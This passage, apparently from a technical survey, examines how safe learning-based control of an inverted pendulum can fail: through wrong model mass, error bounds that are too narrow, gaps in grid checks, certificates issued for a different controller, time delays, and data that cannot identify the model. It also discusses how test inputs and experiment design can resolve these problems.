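If the learner's assumptions are true, every certified set stays inside the current controller's region of attraction with probability at least 1 − δ. Berkenkamp and colleagues proved this in 2017, and their theorem puts no limit on how fast the set may grow. In the last section's example, halving the error bound from 0.02 to 0.01 moves the edge of the certified set from z = 0.62 to z = 2.18 in a single update. If the bound of 0.01 is correct, the pole returns from 2.18 whether the set reached that edge in one update or a hundred. Smaller updates don't protect against a false bound, because they eventually reach the same edge.

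If a certified set contains a state from which the pole falls, either this is one of the failures that the theorem allows with probability up to δ, or one of the theorem's assumptions is false. The theorem assumes that the model's errors stay within the stated bounds, that checking the grid points also covers the states between them, and that the controller in use is the one the program checked. It also assumes that "safe" means the pole returns to upright, and that each torque acts on the pole at the time the model specifies. Any of these assumptions can fail while the certified region keeps growing and shows no sign of a problem.

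### A model with the wrong mass

The prior model in the 2016 experiment, with its mass of 0.10 kg instead of 0.15 kg, also gets the holding limit wrong. This is the largest angle θ at which the motor can hold a resting pole:

sin θ = 0.368 / (mgl)

The assumed mass raises the right-hand side from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the limit from 30 degrees to about 49. At 35 degrees, the model predicts that full torque will accelerate a resting pole back towards the vertical at 3.5 rad/s². The real pole accelerates away from the vertical at 1.4 rad/s², even at full torque.

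| Assumed mass (kg) | Predicted holding limit |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 22° |
| 0.15 (true) | 30° |
| 0.125 | 37° |
| 0.10 | 49° |
| 0.08 | 70° |
| 0.075 | 90° |

The error in the predicted limit grows faster than the error in the assumed mass. Underestimating the mass by 25 grams adds 7 degrees to the predicted limit, and underestimating it by another 25 grams adds 12 more. At half the true mass, the model predicts that the motor can hold the pole at any angle, so the limit disappears. Overestimating the mass only makes the predicted limit too small.

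A learner that has balanced the pole with small corrections may have made hundreds of good predictions and still have the wrong mass. With the motor off and no friction, the mass cancels out of the equation, so heavy and light poles of the same length fall equally fast. The mass matters mainly through the factor 1/(ml²) that multiplies the torque, which is 40 in the wrong model instead of 26.7. At a small torque of 0.02 Nm, the two values give angular accelerations that differ by 0.27 rad/s², but at full torque they differ by 4.9 rad/s².

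With correct error bounds, this learner would have to stay in its starting region until it had measured what larger torques do. An acceleration error of 4.9 rad/s² changes the predicted speed by 0.049 rad/s in a hundredth of a second, which is more than twice the error bound of 0.02 at which the certified set in the last section's table could not grow.

In the 2016 experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues compared the prior model's region, which was too large, with the one their learner certified, which stayed inside the true region. Both estimates start from the same wrong mass and use the same controller and Lyapunov function, so the second stayed within the true region because of the data and the error bounds around the prediction. The prior model is also linear, which lowers its holding limit from 49 to 43 degrees, still far beyond the true 30. This is one simulation with one kind of model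 error, but it shows that underestimating the mass makes the estimated region larger.

Learned safe sets can also be too small. Derajić compared sets learned by neural networks with numerically computed maximal safe sets, for seven systems with at most four state variables. On the inverted pendulum, the set a network learned from sampled data covered only a small part of the maximal set, and on the cart-pole the same training method identified no safe states at all. The comparison measures overlap by intersection over union, which penalises sets for being too large or too small, although only a set that is too large is dangerous for a learner on a real machine.

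### Error bounds that are too narrow

An inaccurate model is still safe to use if its error bounds contain the true dynamics. Suppose the model leaves out a stiff cable that can push the pole outward with an angular acceleration of up to 1 rad/s². The limit on z is then 2.31, as calculated in the last section. A learner whose bounds allow for only 0.5 rad/s² certifies states up to z = 2.44. If the cable pushes with its full force, the pole can't return from states between 2.31 and 2.44.

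The bounds have width βσ, and Berkenkamp and colleagues used β = 2 in their pendulum experiments instead of the much larger theoretical values. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, measured the harm this shortcut can cause. They studied SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a controller's settings by trial and tries only settings it predicts will perform above a safety threshold. They tested it on synthetic functions of one variable, so their numerical results do not transfer directly to a pendulum.

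First they generated 100 random functions and, for each, 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements. With β = 2, the true function left the Gaussian process's bounds at one or more points in an average of 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so some functions must have left the bounds in most data sets and others hardly ever. An engineer with a single machine can't tell which kind of function describes it. These conditions were favourable, because the Gaussian process used exactly the kernel that had generated the functions.

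Next they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, each time from a random safe starting point.

| Error bounds | Runs with at least one unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| β = 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, but with the norm set too low (2.5 instead of 10) | 1,338 |
| Valid formula with the correct norm | 0 |

In the last two rows δ was 0.01, which would permit about 100 failures. Valid bounds therefore failed far less often than δ allows, but calculating them required the function's norm, the number B in the formula for β. Fiedler and colleagues knew it because they had built the function. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) consider it currently impossible to derive such a number for a real system from ordinary engineering knowledge. Guessing very high doesn't solve the problem, because the bounds then become so wide that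 the algorithm stops exploring.

The natural estimate of the norm from data can be dangerously low. Without noise, the Gaussian process's prediction has the smallest norm of all the functions that pass through the data points, and the true function can have a much larger one. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) therefore uses a sampling method that deliberately overestimates the norm, and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm.

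This kind of mistake can also be permanent. The idealised 2017 algorithm keeps the tightest bounds found so far, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) does the same so that its safe set can't shrink. Suppose that at z = 2, where v = 4, early data put the next value of v between 3.90 and 3.96, and later data put it between 3.94 and 4.02. The algorithm keeps the overlap, 3.94 to 3.96, and still counts the state as safe, although the later data allow v to rise. This is sound if both intervals are correct, but if the early one was too narrow, the algorithm retains an error that the later data would otherwise correct. The contradiction becomes obvious only when the intervals don't overlap.

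Bounds can also be too wide, as an experiment with a different simulated pendulum illustrates. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) trained five neural networks on 300 samples of the pendulum's motion under random torques. They defined safe as staying within 0.6π radians (108 degrees) of upright for 0.7 seconds. They then used the networks to compute safe sets in four ways, all by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and compared each set with the one computed from the true equations.

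One baseline used the average of the five networks without accounting for its errors, and its safe set included unsafe states. Another used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error bounds from a separate batch of measurements, here 5,000 with 95% coverage. It gave one bound for all states, which had to be wide enough for the states where the networks were least accurate, and the safe set was empty. A third baseline let the bounds vary with the state but ignored how the error depends on the torque, which made the safe set smaller than necessary.

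Wang and colleagues' own method set the error bounds at three standard deviations of the disagreement among the networks, separately for each state and for the effect of the torque. The resulting safe set lay entirely inside the true one. They also tested the method on a small wheeled robot carrying a payload. The robot left its permitted area from two starting points that the average model judged safe, but stayed inside from two nearby points in the set computed with error bounds.

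This is good evidence that bounds should depend on the state, but the evidence that disagreement among networks gives valid bounds is much weaker. Five networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds only if the true error is within the bounds at every state, and they acknowledge that the bounds might not reflect the errors accurately.

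### Bounds from random functions

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the unknown norm with an assumption that is easier to inspect. The engineer describes how to generate functions that resemble the unknown function by choosing building blocks, such as waves or steps, and a probability distribution for how much of each to use. A computer then draws many random functions from this description and shifts each as little as possible to fit the measurements, after allowing for noise. The highest and lowest values of these functions at each point become the error bounds.

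These bounds rely on the assumption that the true function is one more draw from the same distribution as the m sampled functions. At any one point, it then has only a 1 in (m + 1) chance of being higher than all of them, and the same chance of being lower. Covering every point at once takes more draws. In an example with 1,000 points, a standard formula requires 21,338 functions to ensure, with 99.9% confidence, that the true function has at most a 10% chance of leaving the bounds anywhere. But very few of these functions touch the upper or lower edge, and a refined version of the formula, which counts those that do, required only 674 functions in the final batch.

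The method needs neither a bound on the norm nor a Lipschitz constant. It also works for functions that jump, which a Lipschitz assumption rules out. This could matter for pendulums, because gears with play or a pole that hits a stop can make performance jump as the controller's settings change.

Tokmak and colleagues tested it on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven rotating arm that moves to keep the pole upright. Starting from one safe setting, the program tuned two of the controller's four gains in 20 trials. In every trial, the pole stayed within the required 45 degrees of upright and the arm within the required 90 degrees of its centre. The pole swayed much less with the best setting than with the first.

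The formal guarantee is weaker than this result. It covers each trial separately and, at the values Tokmak and colleagues give for their experiments, allows a 10% chance of failure in each. Over 20 trials, these allowances add up to more than 100%, so there is no guarantee for all the trials together, whereas the 2017 theorem covers all stages of learning together. A stricter limit on failure in each trial would fix this but would require more draws and widen the bounds. The guarantee also applies only to controller settings, each tested in a complete run, and doesn't certify the states from which the pole can recover.

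This approach still depends on the engineer's description. If someone applied it to the worked pendulum by drawing random masses between 0.09 and 0.12 kg, the resulting holding limits would lie between 39 and 56 degrees, and more draws would never produce the true limit of 30 degrees. Tokmak and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong description to future work. Their method does let an engineer look at the random functions and judge whether they are plausible, which is hardly possible with a norm.

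### Gaps in the check

Even with a perfect model, the program can issue a false certificate if it checks too few states. With v = z² and the controller u = −0.5z from the last section, v decreases at z = 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. A program that checked only these values and left out the safety margin would certify everything up to the next grid point at z = 3, past the recovery limit of 2.57. The margin prevents this by requiring v to drop by more than Lτ at each state checked. With L = 13.2 and τ = 0.25, the required drop is 3.3. Since v never drops by more than about 0.12 in a step, the program would certify nothing and the engineer would have to use a finer grid.

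*Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) notes that a stability proof from evenly spaced samples tends to need a huge number of them. It reduces the number by dividing the state space into regions and using several samples and a separate Lipschitz bound for each. Another way to reduce the work is to search for a state where the certificate fails and stop if the search finds none. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) reports the region that survives such a search separately from the region that a formal verifier confirms. For its initial pendulum controller, the two were almost the same size. But a search can miss a small region where the certificate fails, and near an unstable equilibrium one such region is enough to let the pole fall.

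The check can also fail at the edge of the grid. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) points out that a decrease in v at every checked state proves a return only if the level set lies strictly inside the checked area. Otherwise the system can leave that area while v is still falling, and its behavior outside has not been checked. The example v = z² has this problem on the full plane of angle and speed, because its level sets are infinite bands that any finite grid cuts off. The pole can therefore move out of the checked range while z shrinks. In the linear model, the shrinking part of the motion still brings the pole back, but that model is wrong at large angles.

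The margin depends on Lipschitz constants, and if these are set too low, it no longer guarantees that the controller can recover from every state in the region. In the pendulum tests in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, changing these constants significantly affected the size of the final region. An engineer who finds the region too small can enlarge it by lowering the constants, and nothing in the output will show if they are now too low.

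LoSBO, the alternative to SafeOpt that Fiedler and colleagues propose, depends on the constant even more directly. It needs no norm for safety, only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring performance y at one setting, it admits every other setting within a distance d for which

y − E − Ld ≥ h

where h is the safety threshold. If y = 5, E = 0.5, h = 2 and L = 10, it admits settings up to 0.25 away. With the right constants this is safe with certainty, not merely with high probability. But if performance can actually change at a rate of 20, then it may have dropped to −0.5 at that distance, far below the threshold.

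Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers at least understand L and can often derive it from physics or a detailed simulation. Measuring it on the machine is harder to justify, because the measurements have to be safe before anyone knows L. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) instead estimates L from older data and gives conditions under which the estimate holds with high probability. According to the paper, earlier estimation methods came with no certificate of their quality. For an unstable system, old data from near the vertical may not include the steepest changes, where L matters most.

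### A certificate for a different controller

Berkenkamp and colleagues write, "Safety is a property of states under a fixed policy". However, the learner keeps changing its policy, so a region certified for one controller may not be safe under a later one.

Suppose the learner has certified the pendulum up to z = 2.5 with the full torque of 0.368 Nm. An engineer then caps the torque at 0.25 Nm to protect the gearbox. The recovery limit falls to 26.7 × 0.25 / 3.81 = 1.75, so every state between 1.75 and 2.5 is now unsafe, although neither the pole nor the model has changed. A new controller designed to save energy or reduce vibration could also make certified states unsafe if it responds more gently near the edge.

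The 2017 algorithm avoids this by certifying the safe region again each time the controller changes. The risk returns when a program updates the controller more often than the certificate, or when a backup controller takes over in a region certified for a different controller. In the pendulum experiment in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, training the controller and its certificate together produced a verified region 1.16 times as large as training the certificate alone. A learner that kept the larger region but went back to the original controller would have no proof for that region.

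### Staying within limits is not recovery

Many safe-learning methods define safety as a limit on the state, such as "the pole never leans more than 30 degrees". The states that pass this test are nearly the same as the recoverable ones if the method predicts far enough ahead, but the two sets can differ greatly if it predicts only a short time ahead. The pole at 10 degrees moving outward at 2 rad/s can't recover, but under full opposing torque it takes about 0.3 seconds to reach 30 degrees. A program that predicts only the next 0.2 seconds would find no violation and allow the experiment.

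Wang and colleagues' definition of safety has the same gap when applied to the worked pendulum. After 0.7 seconds of full opposing torque, the pole leans about 51 degrees, less than half of the permitted 108, so it counts as safe even though it is certain to fall. A set can therefore be correct by that definition and still contain states from which the pole never returns. This doesn't invalidate their comparison of error bounds, because all the methods had to meet the same definition.

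Some exploration methods keep the safe region within what the controller can recover from by requiring that the system can return. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) restricts exploration to states that the system can both reach and return from. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires every plan to stay within the limits and end in the known safe set for all dynamics consistent with the data. As a result, the learner never discovers safe behaviour that it could reach only through unsafe trials.

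Conversely, a certificate that the pole will come back doesn't guarantee that it will stay within every limit on the way. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020), a policy learned with a Lyapunov-like certificate brought a simulated pendulum to its goal, but took it through a forbidden region first. When both recovery and staying within limits matter, the learner needs a certificate for each.

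### Running out of time

A state can be recoverable and still be lost because the right torque comes too late. Let ρ be the size of z as a fraction of its limit, 2.57. With the motor off, z grows like e^(λt), so it reaches the limit after

t = ln(1/ρ)/λ

If the motor applies full torque in the wrong direction, it pushes z outward as hard as the instability would at the limit itself. The rate of change is then λ(z + 2.57), so z + 2.57 grows exponentially. It starts at (1 + ρ) times 2.57 and the pole is lost when it reaches twice 2.57, which takes

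t = ln(2/(1 + ρ))/λ

The last column of the table shows how long full torque in the *right* direction needs to cut z in half.

| ρ | Angle, if at rest | Lost with motor off (s) | Lost with wrong full torque (s) | z halved with correct full torque (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7° | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 14° | 0.18 | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 21° | 0.075 | 0.035 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.45 |
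| 0.99 | 28° | 0.003 | 0.001 | 1.03 |

At nine tenths of the limit, the learner has less than a sixth of the time to react that it has at half the limit, and recovery takes four times as long. Near the limit, the time left with the motor off is roughly (1 − ρ)/λ, so halving the remaining margin also halves the time the learner has to notice a mistake. The motor's advantage over the instability shrinks in the same proportion, so the pole also spends longer in the region where another mistake would be unrecoverable.

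An experiment certified as safe can fail for this reason alone. In the last section, a learner with certified states up to z = 2.18 could apply full torque in the wrong direction at z = 1.9 for one step of a hundredth of a second, which takes z to 2.07. The certificate covers only that one step. If a delay in the electronics makes the torque last two hundredths of a second, z reaches 2.25, outside the certified set. After four hundredths, z is 2.64 and the controller can no longer keep the pole from falling.

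Slow sampling can also destabilize a good controller. The controller u = −0.5z works almost up to the limit when it updates the torque every hundredth of a second. If it updates only every 0.2 seconds, each correction overshoots by more than the last, taking z from 0.1 to −0.19 and then to 0.34. In the linear model, the torque limit stops this growth before the pole falls, but the pole rocks from side to side and never settles. Full torque in the wrong direction takes only 0.18 seconds to lose a pole that began exactly upright, so a single wrong step of 0.2 seconds would be enough.

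In *Reachability-based safe learning for optimal control problem*, Fedorov and Candelieri (2018) point out that the time step has to be short enough for the learner to react, but that shorter steps require more computation. They simulated an inverted pendulum with steps of 0.2 seconds, though its parameters may differ from those of the worked example. A Gaussian process learned an unknown disturbance while the program chose the torques most likely to keep the pole within 45 degrees of upright and bring it to a target. Looking two steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds, took up to 200 seconds of computing per decision, which is too slow to control a real pendulum.

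In four rounds of 40 steps without exploration, the program learned the disturbance and kept the pole within the limit. But most of the measurements lay near the vertical and along a single line, and the model stayed uncertain about much of the supposedly safe range. Fedorov and Candelieri then added exploration by occasionally moving the target to the state in the safe range where the model was least certain. The variance of the predictions fell greatly, but the controller became "more prone to failures". They base the claim about failures on a plot of the visited states and give no failure counts, so the size of the effect is unknown.

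## What data does a model need near the upright position?

A controller that keeps the pole almost motionless produces poor data for learning how the pole moves. The angles and speeds stay close to zero, so sensor noise hides most of the effect of gravity and friction. The torque also follows a fixed rule based on angle and speed, so the learner can't separate the effect of the torque from that of the lean. Averaging more measurements reduces the noise but doesn't help separate these effects.

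### Small motions and sensor noise

Suppose the gravity coefficient in the learner's model, 19.62 in the true equation, is wrong by 10%, and the measured change in speed over a hundredth of a second has a random error of about 0.005 rad/s. When the pole leans half a degree, the wrong coefficient changes the predicted speed by 0.00017 rad/s, which is 29 times smaller than the noise. The learner has to average about 850 measurements to bring the noise down to the size of the effect, compared with about two when the pole leans 10 degrees.

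The curvature of the gravity torque is even harder to detect. The difference between θ and sin θ grows with the cube of the angle, so at 5 degrees it is less than 1/200 of its value at 30 degrees. As the example with the wrong mass showed, the small corrections that balance the pole also provide little information about the effect of full torque.

### Two models that no measurement can tell apart

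Let the controller be u = −θ − 0.2θ', which balances the pole well. Before rounding, the friction and input coefficients of the true linearised equation are 1.333 and 26.67. Substituting the controller into that equation gives

θ'' = 19.62θ − 1.333θ' − 26.67(θ + 0.2θ') = −7.05θ − 6.67θ'

Now take a false model, θ'' = 12.95θ − 2.67θ' + 20u, with weaker gravity, more friction and a weaker motor. The same substitution gives

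θ'' = 12.95θ − 2.67θ' − 20(θ + 0.2θ') = −7.05θ − 6.67θ'

The two equations are identical, so from any starting state both models predict the same angles, speeds, accelerations and torques as long as the controller runs below the motor's limit. Any number of measurements taken below that limit would fit both models equally well, with or without noise.

The two models differ on safety, however. The linear holding limit is 26.67 × 0.368 / 19.62 = 0.50 radians for the true model and 20 × 0.368 / 12.95 = 0.57 radians for the false one. The false model also gives a growth rate of 2.5 per second instead of 3.8, and it predicts that the pole can be recovered from 10 degrees and 2 rad/s, when in fact it cannot.

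The false model is one of infinitely many that fit the same data. Any input coefficient b fits if the gravity coefficient is b − 7.05 and the friction coefficient is 6.67 − 0.2b.

| Input coefficient | Gravity coefficient | Friction coefficient | Linear holding limit (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3 | 26.3 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 26.67 (true) | 19.62 | 1.33 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 12.95 | 2.67 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 2.95 | 4.67 | 1.25 |
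| 7.05 | 0 | 5.26 | no limit |

The last row describes a pole without gravity, which would not fall over with the motor off. Even this model fits every observation of the balanced pole.

The same thing happens in any linear system with a fixed linear controller. If the controller is u = Kx, the next state Ax + Bu becomes (A + BK)x. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026) point out in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* that the data then depend on A and B only through A + BK. A learner that always applies the best controller for its current model may therefore keep collecting data that can never correct the model.

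### When the wrong model matters

Some uses of a model don't require resolving this ambiguity. The controller u = −θ − 0.2θ' stabilises every model in the table, because they all behave identically under it. In *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference*, Werner and Peherstorfer (2025) prove a general version of this result for linear systems. Data from a single stabilising controller don't vary enough to identify the system, but they are enough to find a controller that stabilises every system consistent with them, provided the recorded states point in enough different directions. Data recorded with the input at zero are never enough to find such a controller for an unstable system.

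Finding the *best* controller is harder. In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) calls a change to the model invisible if it leaves the motion under the optimal controller unchanged. If an invisible change would alter the optimal controller, the learner has to disturb the system to detect it, and in the worst case its extra cost grows like the square root of the running time instead of the logarithm. Liu proves that when the cost function penalizes inputs and the state matrix is invertible, as it is for the sampled pendulum, any invisible changes include at least one that alters the optimal controller. Under these conditions, the learner needs to identify every unknown coefficient.

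Vignola and colleagues show that this is no longer true when inputs cost nothing. Their one-dimensional example carries over to the pendulum's unstable coordinate. In steps of a hundredth of a second, it obeys

next z = 1.039z + 0.272u

When inputs are not penalized, the best controller is u = −(1.039/0.272)z, which brings z to zero in one step. If the model's estimates of both coefficients are 1% too low, their ratio is still correct, so the controller and the data it produces are unchanged.

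But their linear system has no torque limit. For the pendulum, the limit of recovery is 0.272 × 0.368 / 0.039 = 2.57, and lowering both coefficients by 1% raises the predicted limit to about 3.5. A controller with this error can still balance the pole, but relying on the predicted limit could let the pole lean too far to recover. A learner therefore needs better data to enlarge its certified set than to balance the pole well.

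### Breaking the tie with small test torques

Suppose the learner adds a small torque η to the controller's output, so that u = −θ − 0.2θ' + η. The true model then predicts θ'' = −7.05θ − 6.67θ' + 26.67η, and the false one predicts the same except that the last term is 20η. If η is 0.05 Nm, the predicted accelerations differ by 0.33 rad/s².

At the same noise level as before, the learner can switch η at random between 0.05 and −0.05 Nm every hundredth of a second. After 100 steps, or one second, it can estimate the input coefficient to within about 1, which is easily accurate enough to rule out 20. Once these torques have been applied for a while, they typically tilt the pole by about 0.8 degrees and move z by 0.08, only 3% of the limit. The tilt stays this small because the torque keeps switching direction. A constant torque of 0.05 Nm would tilt the pole by about 11 degrees.

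A short, strong pulse works even better. Applying full torque for 0.01 s from upright changes the speed by 0.098 rad/s in the true model and 0.074 rad/s in the false one. The difference is five times the noise, so one pulse is fairly conclusive. The pulse also tests full torque while raising z only to about 0.1. Alternatively, the learner could switch between two controllers. With u = −1.5θ − 0.2θ', the coefficient of θ becomes −20.4 in the true model and −17.1 in the false one, so data from both controllers together fit only the true model. The learner would have to certify the second controller first.

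Without noise, Werner and Peherstorfer need only as many extra independent inputs as the system has motors, which is one for the pendulum. With noise, it also matters how large the variations are. Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, use an error bound for the estimated coefficients that is proportional to

σ / √(nq)

where σ is the noise, n is the number of measurements and q is the mean square of the data in the direction in which they vary least. Control engineers call data persistently exciting when the inputs vary richly enough to keep q above zero. Under the fixed controller, θ + 0.2θ' + u is always zero, so q is zero and the bound is infinite for any n.

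The test torques make q positive, but the pole still leans less than a degree, so the angle is now one of the directions in which the data vary least. The learner would need about 14 times as many measurements to estimate the gravity coefficient as precisely as the input coefficient. Larger leans would provide the same information much faster.

Lu and colleagues developed their method for cooling data centres. It starts from one constant action known to be safe, such as running the fans at full speed, and the learner then tries actions in a gradually growing range around it. No constant torque keeps a pole upright, so for a pendulum the method has to start from a stabilising controller and apply the growing range to η.

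Vignola and colleagues' algorithm adds random inputs to a known stabilising controller during a short warm-up, then stops adding them and keeps refitting the model. They simulated a linearised upright cart-pole for 700,000 steps, including a 2,000-step warm-up. One learner knew the pole's length, which sets the ratio between the accelerations of the cart and the pole when a force acts on the cart, but did not know the motor's strength. It lost little performance while learning, whereas the losses of a second learner that did not know the pole's length grew visibly faster.

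Measuring the pole's length also helps with the single pendulum. Its gravity coefficient is g/l, so the false model implies a pole 76 cm long, which a ruler would disprove. An aircraft or a flexible robot has no equally simple check, so ruling out false models depends more on the test inputs.

### Which states and torques to measure

Test torques show the effect of the motor, but the model also has to predict the pole's motion in states the pole rarely visits. Under u = −θ − 0.2θ', every motion is the sum of a slow part that decays at 1.3 per second and a fast part that decays at 5.3 per second. After half a second, the fast part has dropped to 7% of its initial size and the slow part to 52%. From then on, the pole's state stays close to the line θ' = −1.3θ as it moves towards zero. Angle and speed are proportional on this line, so data from it can't separate the effects of gravity and friction,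 however many times the pole returns along it. The learner has to start runs from different combinations of angle and speed, or apply torques that push the state off the line as the pole returns.

The model needs data from a moving pole because an error in the modelled friction changes the estimated limit of recovery. If the model has twice the true friction, the highest speed at which the pole can swing through the vertical and still recover appears to be 2.98 rad/s instead of 2.57 rad/s. Releasing the pole from rest at many angles and measuring only its initial acceleration cannot reveal this error, because friction is zero at rest.

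The data should include the torques the controller will use. Near the edge of the recoverable band, this means full torque. Tests at small torques would miss the fault in a motor that follows small commands exactly but delivers 10% less than commanded at the top of its range, which lowers the true holding limit from 30 to 27 degrees.

Finally, to enlarge its certified set, the learner needs data from states just inside the edge, where it has little room to vary the torque. At z = 2, the motor must push inward with at least 0.286 Nm of its 0.368 Nm to stop z from growing. At z = 2.5 it must use at least 0.357 Nm, which leaves only about 0.01 Nm to vary. It can therefore be better for a pendulum learner to measure the torque's effect near the vertical, where a full-strength pulse carries little risk, and use runs near the edge to learn how gravity and friction change. This works only if the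 torque has the same effect everywhere. It would not work on a cart-pole, where the same push on the cart turns a leaning pole less than an upright one.

*Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* (2026) finds that random test inputs can be enough to identify the unknown weights in a model that is a weighted sum of known functions, if those functions are real-analytic. A function is real-analytic if a power series describes it around every point, as is true of the sine in the pendulum equation. Random inputs may fail for other functions, even infinitely differentiable ones. Dry friction, a mechanical stop and the torque limit all introduce kinks or jumps, so an engineer who expects them should plan measurements on both sides of each.

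### One-step and multi-step fitting

The learner can fit its model in two ways. In one-step fitting, it predicts the next state from each measured state and compares the prediction with the next measurement. In multi-step fitting, it feeds each prediction back into the model and compares the result with the measurements several steps later.

Near an unstable equilibrium, the second method magnifies some errors far more than others. Suppose the model adds the same small error e to its prediction of z at each step of a hundredth of a second. If the program replays the recorded torques, the total error in z is about 12e after 10 steps and 147e after 50. The same error in the shrinking part of the motion never exceeds about 20e. A multi-step fit therefore forces the program to predict z accurately. In long sequences, however, an error of 0.01 in the measured starting value of z grows to 0.45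 in a second, and the program may then adjust the model to fit sensor noise.

The program replays the recorded torques instead of recomputing them from the predicted states. If it recomputed them with the same fixed controller, every model in the table above would produce the same motion again.

*Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one-step and multi-step models for linear systems. When the form of the model is correct, one-step models have the lowest prediction error in the long run. When the model has the wrong form because the sensors don't capture the full state, predicting several steps ahead directly can be much more accurate. This applies to a pendulum with only an angle sensor, since one angle reading doesn't show whether the pole is swinging toward upright or away from it. If the sensors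 also measure speed, one-step fitting is the natural choice for a Lyapunov certificate, which uses only one-step predictions. Short multi-step predictions are still a good check on the error in z.

### Resets and short runs

Without a controller, the pole soon falls, so a single long recording would contain mostly data from after the fall. Several short runs provide more measurements near the vertical, and each can start in a different direction.

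Werner and Peherstorfer's simulations offer some evidence on the value of restarts. Their method computes a controller from the data so far, uses it to choose the next input, and recomputes the controller with the resulting measurement. The first inputs are random because there is no controller yet. They compared this method with random inputs in a single run and in several restarted runs, on five systems with thousands of state variables each. The table shows how many evaluations of the system each approach needed before it found a stabilising controller.

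| System | Adaptive inputs | Random inputs, one run | Random inputs, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overheating machine tool | 14 | 22 | 24 |
| Chemical reactor | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Growing crystal | 16 | 70 | 30 |
| Flow behind an obstacle | 10 | 250 | 120 |
| Power network | 20 | none within 300 | none within 300 |

Restarts more than halved the number for the crystal and the flow, but made little or no difference for the machine tool and the reactor. Choosing the inputs adaptively helped in all five cases because it keeps the system near its equilibrium, where a linear description is accurate, whereas random inputs can let the state grow without bound or enter a cycle. These results are for stabilisation close to the equilibrium and don't show how quickly a learner could certify a larger region.

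Unlike a simulated pole, which can be restarted at any time, a real one needs a person or a backup controller to bring it upright again, so the learner has to plan for the reset before it starts a run. The method in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) estimates how likely each controller is to keep the system safe and how likely it is to end the run in a region where a reset is possible. Among the controllers that meet both requirements after allowing for uncertainty, it picks the one it has the least information about. For the pendulum, the small initial region where the first controller works would be a natural place to end each run. The method needs at least one run known to be safe and to end in the reset region. Brogat-Motte and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-dimensional system with random disturbances, not on a pendulum.

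### Choosing inputs while the system runs

Many recent methods choose inputs during the run instead of fixing them beforehand. *Online design of experiments by active learning for nonlinear system identification* (2025) reports that this takes less data than using random inputs on several nonlinear test systems. *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems* (2026) describes a method that learns from one continuous run and aims to predict accurately over a region of states and inputs that the engineer specifies. For the pendulum, that region could include the edge of the certified set.

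*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) presents the most recent method with explicit safety limits. The method chooses each input to trade off control performance against information, and keeps the predicted output within safe limits for all models that remain plausible. It needs no informative data at the start. But it assumes a stable system, and describes that system by its response to a brief push, cut off once the response has died away. The method therefore doesn't apply directly to an upright pole, whose response to a push grows.

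One way around this would be to treat the pole and its stabilising controller as one stable system with input η. The input coefficient appears separately in the response to η, so the learner could use the known controller to work out the gravity and friction coefficients. Liu and Khosravi describe an earlier method that adds a bounded test signal to a stabilising controller in this way. They say this method limits only the extra motion caused by the signal and doesn't guarantee that the total motion stays within safe limits.

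### Up to 100,000 points on a simulated pendulum

In *Safe Interactive Model-Based Learning* (2019), Gallieri, Mirrazavi Salehian and colleagues trained a neural network model on growing amounts of data from a simulated pendulum whose motor could not bring it back from beyond 60 degrees. The only physics built into the network was that speed is the rate of change of angle. They trained it on sequences of 10 steps, then used it to compute a controller and a safe set.

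Gallieri and colleagues collected 100,000 data points using an initial controller that responded only to the angle. They added random perturbations to the starting states and torques, and doubled the size of the perturbations after every 10,000 points. The safe set tended to grow as the model became more certain, but it stopped growing after 90,000 points, when it was still smaller than it could have been.

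The number of points and their spread increased together, so the experiment can't show which was responsible for the improvement. The result at 90,000 points also depends partly on how the network was trained. When Gallieri and colleagues first retrained it from scratch on more data, its uncertainty sometimes rose in regions it had already learned, and the safe set shrank. They fixed this in part by penalising any increase in uncertainty on the training data. The penalty makes progress steadier but, like the rule of keeping the tightest bounds found so far, it can preserve bounds that were too narrow.

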